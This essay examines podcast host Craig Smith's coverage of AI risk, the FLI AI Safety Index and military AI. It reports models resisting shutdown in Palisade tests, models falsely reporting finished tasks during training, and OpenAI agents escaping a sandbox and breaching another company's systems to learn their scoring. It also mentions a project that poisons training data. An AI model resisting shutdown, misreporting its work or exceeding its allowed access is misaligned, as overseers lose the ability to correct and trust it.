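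Bengio and Leahy share some of this concern. Bengio named the concentration of expertise, power and capital among the harms of AI, and the notes to Leahy's second interview mention the risk of leaving the technology "in the hands of a few". But they want public oversight, while LeCun wants wider access. They object to open release mainly because nobody can take a model back once people have copied it, and because users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. These are weak reasons to restrict a model that only helps people write letters, but much stronger ones if the model could help someone cause mass deaths.

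In 2026 LeCun told French Tech Journal that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", and he has left Meta to build systems on his own architecture. He sees the models' faults as a reason to replace them, not to slow the field down. He also argued for open source in a speech to the United Nations that year. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* and concluded from it that fears about AI are overblown. One can agree with LeCun about open source and still reject that conclusion, because a danger can be real even if companies exaggerate it to keep out competitors.

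Hinton is missing from this group. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, but he doesn't seem to have returned to Smith's show. His latest interview in the listings, from that January, is about the forward-forward algorithm. He discussed his departure with Pieter Abbeel, the robotics researcher and Smith's guest in episode 13, in Robot Brains' *Geoff Hinton Returns* (2023). The Robot Brains interview came out on the same day as Leahy's first interview.

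### Ladish and the shutdown tests

The arguments of 2023 were mostly about systems that didn't exist yet. When Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research came on the show in December 2025, he and Smith could discuss experiments in which some models had interfered with their own shutdown. According to Eye on A.I., they also discussed how different models responded and how the initial instructions in a test affected the results.

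The dispute over these tests centres on the influence of the instructions. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version and argued that the models were confused, not trying to survive. The models had been told to finish a set of tasks and also to allow the shutdown, but not clearly told which mattered more. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the models complied.

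In May 2026, Ladish responded to criticisms of the tests in a Cognitive Revolution interview, *All Compute Is Food*. According to its introduction, models sometimes resisted shutdown even when the researchers had explicitly told them to allow it. Confusion may therefore explain some of the results but probably not all.

Neither explanation requires the model to have a will to live. Leahy's robot doesn't have one either, and a model that prioritizes finishing its task over allowing shutdown is behaving much as he predicted. For safety, it matters more whether a clear instruction reliably solves the problem. If it does, developers can write better instructions. If it works for most models most of the time, the failures still matter, because a company may run thousands of agents at once. We can't tell from the tests whether a model would resist in ordinary use, where the situation and the stakes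 are different.

Ladish expects the problem to get worse. In Poddtoppen's *All Compute Is Food*, he argues that developers are training models on longer tasks, and that this training can reward deception. If a model falsely reports that it has finished a job and the automatic checks miss this, the training strengthens whatever led to the false report. Long tasks give a model more chances to do this and are harder to check. Ladish concludes that only an international agreement to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones, can prevent a loss of control.

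Smith has also covered self-improvement from the other side, interviewing Sharon Zhou of the chip maker AMD in February 2026 about language models that write faster code for the chips they run on. Eye on A.I. (2026) lists thirty interviews from January to early May, including Zhou's, and none is mainly about losing control of AI. Among the later listings, which run to the end of July, the interview with Devvret Rishi probably comes closest. According to Eye on A.I., he and Smith discussed four major outages that Amazon's cloud business reported within 90 days of deploying coding agents, and who is responsible when unwatched agents go wrong.

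### Escaped agents and a six-week delay

In 2023, Leahy and Smith discussed the difficulty of confining AI. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company's systems without being told to, according to PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*. METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

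Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, rejects the idea that the machines went rogue. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the incident. She also thinks talk of autonomy and intent suits OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful and the company look less to blame.

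Khlaaf may well be right about the engineering, but her explanation doesn't remove the worry about control. Bengio and Leahy never claimed that a system would need human-like intent to be dangerous. If METR is right about the motive, the agents pursued something that was useful to them in the test but that nobody had asked for, much as Bengio's argument about rewards would suggest. The incident is weaker evidence about whether confinement can work at all, because the sandbox was poorly built and a better one might have held these agents. Leahy was concerned about far more capable systems, for which we have no test.

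The laboratories kept training stronger systems after the letter of March 2023, but by 2026 about 1,337 employees of the leading Western laboratories had signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. Clark, Smith's first guest and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the statement in his newsletter as one of the pleas that follow warning shots.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Bengio and the other signatories had asked every laboratory to pause for at least six months, whereas Anthropic delayed one model and continued its smaller-scale research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three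 days. The estimate is low partly because one company can't hold back its competitors, which is why the signatories had asked all of them to stop together.

The biologist Kate Adamala, another of Smith's guests, told him about the campaign she led in 2024 to halt research on mirror life. These would be cells made from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems couldn't detect them, and they might multiply uncontrollably in the environment. Biologists had the advantage of acting before anyone had made such a cell or built a business on it, whereas ChatGPT had been on the market for four months when Bengio signed the AI pause letter.

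## What Smith himself has said about AI risk

Smith mostly leaves arguments about AI's dangers to his guests. His own clearest statement is the short essay introducing the 2023 Sutskever transcript. Since then he has reported on AI safety for Forbes. He has also devoted many episodes to a different risk, that a rival country will get ahead.

### "AI will not eat us"

The HackerNoon essay begins with people who worry that companies and researchers are in "a mad dash" to build the most advanced AI. Smith answers that "hundreds of incisive minds" are already studying what could go wrong and how to avoid it. He says that nobody knows the future, and that the effects of AI are as hard to imagine as those of social media were when the internet was new. He expects both good and bad effects, but says of powerful AI, "It can't be stopped, but it can be understood." He therefore advises readers not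 to overreact or withdraw "like turtles from the bright sun".

Many people were working on the dangers, but that doesn't show that they will succeed in time or that the companies will listen to them. Bengio and Leahy, who were among them, were not reassured.

The point that nobody knows what AI will do works against Smith's conclusion, because it means nobody can promise that AI won't eat us. Social media is also an awkward comparison, because its harms became clear only after many people had come to depend on it. That is a reason to examine AI closely early on, as Smith recommends.

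He is probably right that AI can't be stopped, if he means that people will keep building it in some form. But the pause letter called only for a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems, which very few companies could build. And if AI really is unstoppable, its dangers are more serious.

Smith takes his closing image from the *Odyssey*. He compares GPT-4 to Polyphemus, the one-eyed giant who traps Odysseus and his crew in a cave, "intending to eat them". Odysseus blinds the giant and escapes, and Smith concludes from this that AI will not eat us. But the story could also support worries about AI. In Homer, Polyphemus eats six of the men before the others get out. They are in the cave only because Odysseus wanted to meet its owner, although his crew had begged him to leave. Odysseus can't kill the sleeping giant, because nobody else is strong enough to move the stone that blocks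 the entrance. After the escape, Polyphemus calls down a curse, and none of the crew gets home alive.

Smith made the comparison while introducing an interview and didn't develop it into an argument, so it would be unfair to hold him to every detail. The essay is better evidence of his mood in early 2023, when he was curious and rather impatient with alarm about AI, than of a considered position.

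It also fits badly with the questions he asks in the interview. When explaining what GPT stands for, Smith writes that training on text teaches the model "to understand the world" and that it can "create new thoughts". But in the interview he objects that such models have no grasp of the reality behind language. Sutskever may have persuaded him in the meantime, or Smith may have been simplifying for general readers.

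Although the essay opens with the fear of moving too fast, the edited transcript contains no questions about misuse or loss of control. Smith did ask about the electricity that training consumes, and whether a large enough model could find a solution that satisfied everybody in conflicts that seemed unresolvable. Sutskever was more cautious, saying he could imagine citizens telling an AI system how they would like things to be, but that this "opens a whole lot of questions".

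### Reporting for Forbes

Smith's Forbes articles are journalism, so their subjects are a poor guide to his opinions. The title *What Exactly Do Large Language Models Really Understand?* returns to the question he had asked Sutskever. On 9 December 2025 he covered a scorecard of AI companies under the headline *Is Big Tech Keeping Us Safe From AI? Latest Measure Says No*. On 21 January 2026 he wrote about Poison Fountain, a project that tries to damage AI models by feeding corrupted text to the programs that collect their training data.

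The "no" in the headline is the verdict of the experts who graded the companies, so it doesn't show that Smith has changed his mind about "AI will not eat us". Writing about people who sabotage AI doesn't show that he sympathises with them either. The scorecard covers privacy and self-harm as well as human extinction, so he could agree that the companies are careless and still doubt that AI will destroy anybody.

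### The AI Safety Index

The scorecard is the AI Safety Index, a project of the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the pause letter. Smith covered the edition that *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced on 2 December, a week before his article.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies in six areas:

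- Risk assessment: whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them.
- Current harms: how models do on safety benchmarks, and how the company handles matters such as privacy.
- Safety frameworks: the company's rules for identifying and dealing with serious risks.
- Existential safety: its strategy and research for keeping control of very capable AI.
- Governance: its legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
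- Information sharing: what it discloses, and how it deals with regulators.

The institute collected evidence on 35 indicators up to 8 November 2025. Much of it was public, and five of the companies also answered a survey. A panel of eight, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng and the activist Sneha Revanur, then gave letter grades for each area. They graded companies against an absolute standard rather than against each other, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4 points and an F is 0.

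| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | B | C+ | C+ | D | B- | A- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | B | C- | C+ | D | C+ | B |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C+ | C | C+ | D | C- | C |
| xAI | D (1.17) | D | F | D+ | F | D | C |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D+ | D | D- | F | D | C- |
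| Meta | D (1.10) | D | D+ | D+ | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | D | D+ | F | F | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D | D+ | F | F | D+ | D+ |

No company got more than a D for existential safety. The index's main criticism was that all eight were racing to build AI smarter than people and none had presented an explicit plan for controlling it. Hundreds of clever people may have been studying the dangers, as Smith said in 2023, but the lack of a plan more than two years later makes that less reassuring.

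Russell wanted proof that a company could keep the yearly risk of losing control below one in a hundred million, the standard he cites for nuclear reactors. He said that AI executives admit to risks of one in ten or even one in three. Those figures aren't yearly, but a one-in-ten risk spread evenly over a century would still be about one in a thousand each year, a hundred thousand times his limit. The comparison is imperfect, though, because engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of its parts, while the executives' numbers are little more than guesses.

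Having no plan is worse the closer superintelligence is. LeCun, who expects it to arrive gradually, could argue that nobody can write a useful plan for a machine that nobody yet knows how to build. The index partly allows for this, since a company can also satisfy its recommendation by making clear that it doesn't intend to build such a system.

A more common objection is that the institute isn't a neutral examiner. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute had recruited public figures from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon to sign a statement opposing work that could lead to superintelligence. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, wants "an FDA for AI", under which companies would have to convince experts that their models were safe before selling them.

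The objection has some merit, because companies get credit on the index for agreeing with the institute. One of its 35 indicators is whether a company endorsed the superintelligence statement, another is whether it took part in the institute's own survey, and a third is its stance on safety regulation. But all three are among the ten indicators for information sharing, and they don't seem to have dominated even that area. Cumming notes that Z.ai got only a C- there, although its chief executive signed the statement. The complaint about missing plans doesn't depend on these indicators.

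Another limitation of the index, whoever publishes it, is that it depends heavily on what companies disclose. A secretive company could score badly despite good practices, and excellent documents could earn a company a good score even if its models aren't much safer.

The next edition came out in July 2026, with seven reviewers, 37 indicators and nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic again came first with a C+, while OpenAI slipped to a C, level with Google DeepMind. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In December only 0.19 points had separated the fourth company from the eighth, so a change of rank among them means little. xAI's drop from a D to an F is more informative. DeepSeek and Mistral, a French company new to the index, also failed.

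The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems reached specified danger thresholds. Changes to written commitments are easier to check than most of what the index measures, and finding them doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinion of superintelligence.

Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. It also shared LeCun's worry about a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. But users can also remove controls, so an examiner has some reason to mark open release down. Mistral also hadn't answered the survey, which probably lowered its grade.

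### AI as a contest between states

The July index also highlighted military work, which several AI companies once broadly prohibited. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Tegmark told Axios. Smith has followed this side of AI since the podcast began. In episode 3, according to Eye on A.I., he and Misha Bilenko of Yandex discussed Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever dominates AI will rule the world.

Kai-Fu Lee followed on 22 October 2018, and the notes in Eye on A.I. summarise the thesis of his new book. Lee argued that China had already caught up with the United States in AI and was about to overtake it because, although it might lag in basic research, it was very good at turning known methods into working products.

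By 2019 Smith himself was describing an AI race. In the notes to episode 16, an interview with two executives of the defence contractor Anduril, he called it "an implicit race" among the great powers, particularly China, Russia and the United States. He and his guests discussed whether American engineers' resistance to defence work was holding the country back. He opened episode 22 by telling listeners that a race was under way to build AI into national security.

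His guest in that episode was Brendan McCord, who wrote the Pentagon's AI strategy. Smith told him that critics thought the United States lacked a well-defined strategy like those of China, Russia and even France. He also offered a defence he had heard from one of the Anduril executives, that central planning suits centralised states, which America isn't.

McCord worried less about what China was doing than about what the United States was failing to do. He thought the largest gaps were in economic competitiveness and the future of democracy, not in defence. One of his examples, on public opinion, was the response to a church bombing in the southern Philippines. China gave about $700,000 to families and publicised the gift skilfully on social media. The United States, which by his estimate gave the Philippines more than $200 million in development and military aid, played down its role.

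McCord also wanted the government to use its buying power to create a market for safe and ethical AI, as it had done for clean energy. If that worked, safety would help companies compete rather than only slowing one side down. The policy would have less effect on systems that a rival government builds for itself, since American purchasing rules don't apply to them.

Later in 2019 Smith interviewed Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, who together chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They talked about persuading a sceptical private sector to help the government, and about staying engaged with China without harming American interests.

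The following year Smith was working for the commission. In Eye on AI's *Biodata as an instrument of National Power* (December 2020), he said he was one of its special government employees and was hosting its podcast series in that role. He had therefore started before 2021, the date in his Forbes biography. One six-episode series covered the commission's recommendations to Congress for the first quarter of 2020, and another covered those for the third.

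Most of the recommendations were practical. In Smith's *Episode 40*, Jason Matheny proposed closer work with allies and war games involving AI, and in Smith's *Episode 48*, Mignon Clyburn proposed an academy to train civil servants in digital technology. China was often the reason for urgency. Eye on AI's *Turning AI from a Tool to a Teammate with Ken Ford* is partly about freeing American research from bureaucracy to compete with "nimbler countries such as China". According to the notes to Smith's *AI and National Security*, the commission's director, Ylli Bajraktari, called for swift action against Chinese efforts to beat the United States in deploying AI around the world.

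Smith disclosed his position, as he had disclosed the sponsored episodes. But he worked for the government body whose members he was interviewing, so these conversations are weak evidence of what he would have concluded as an independent reporter.

He did push back on details. The guest in December was Chris Darby, a commissioner who ran In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the American intelligence agencies. The commission wanted to challenge the private sector to use quantum computers for tasks such as optimising military supply chains. Smith said this seemed "a little early", because such machines had really been shown to work only in theory. He also asked whether making more computer chips in the United States would hurt Taiwan and South Korea, allies that had built their economies partly on that industry. Darby replied that nobody was asking them to close their plants. Smith said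 he meant that an American plant would still take some of their orders.

The dangers discussed in this interview come mainly from people and governments. Darby said the thought of a pathogen engineered to be lethal kept him awake more than the nuclear threat did. He also worried about the large collection of genetic data held by BGI, a Chinese sequencing company, because Chinese law could require it to share the data with the intelligence services.

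Smith himself says fairly little about China in these episodes. He treats the race as a fact and China as one of the leaders. In the notes to episode 8, he warns that Europe could fall behind, given "the growing dominance of North America and China". Lee and the commission make the larger claims, that China would overtake the United States or that its gains call for urgent action. Smith discussed his guests' common themes and the guests who had surprised him in AI Today's *Interview with Craig Smith, host of Eye on AI podcast* (September 2021), but those themes and guests aren't named in the published summary.

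His interest in military AI has since moved from strategy to the battlefield. In a 2026 episode he spoke to Alexander Palamarchuk, an engineer who develops drones for Ukraine's Azov Brigade and was calling from about 18 kilometres behind the front line. The promotional notes alongside Anghami's *Episode 17* include the line that the world's most consequential arms race "isn't nuclear, it's software". A nuclear war could still kill far more people than any drone program, but software is easier to copy than a warhead and harder for an inspector to count, so an agreement to limit it would be difficult to enforce.

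For someone in Palamarchuk's position, the immediate danger is falling behind, and a pause would make sense only if Russia paused too. This is a better reason to think AI can't be stopped than any in the 2023 essay. It isn't reassuring about the outcome, because each side can cite the other as its reason to continue, even if both would be safer stopping together.
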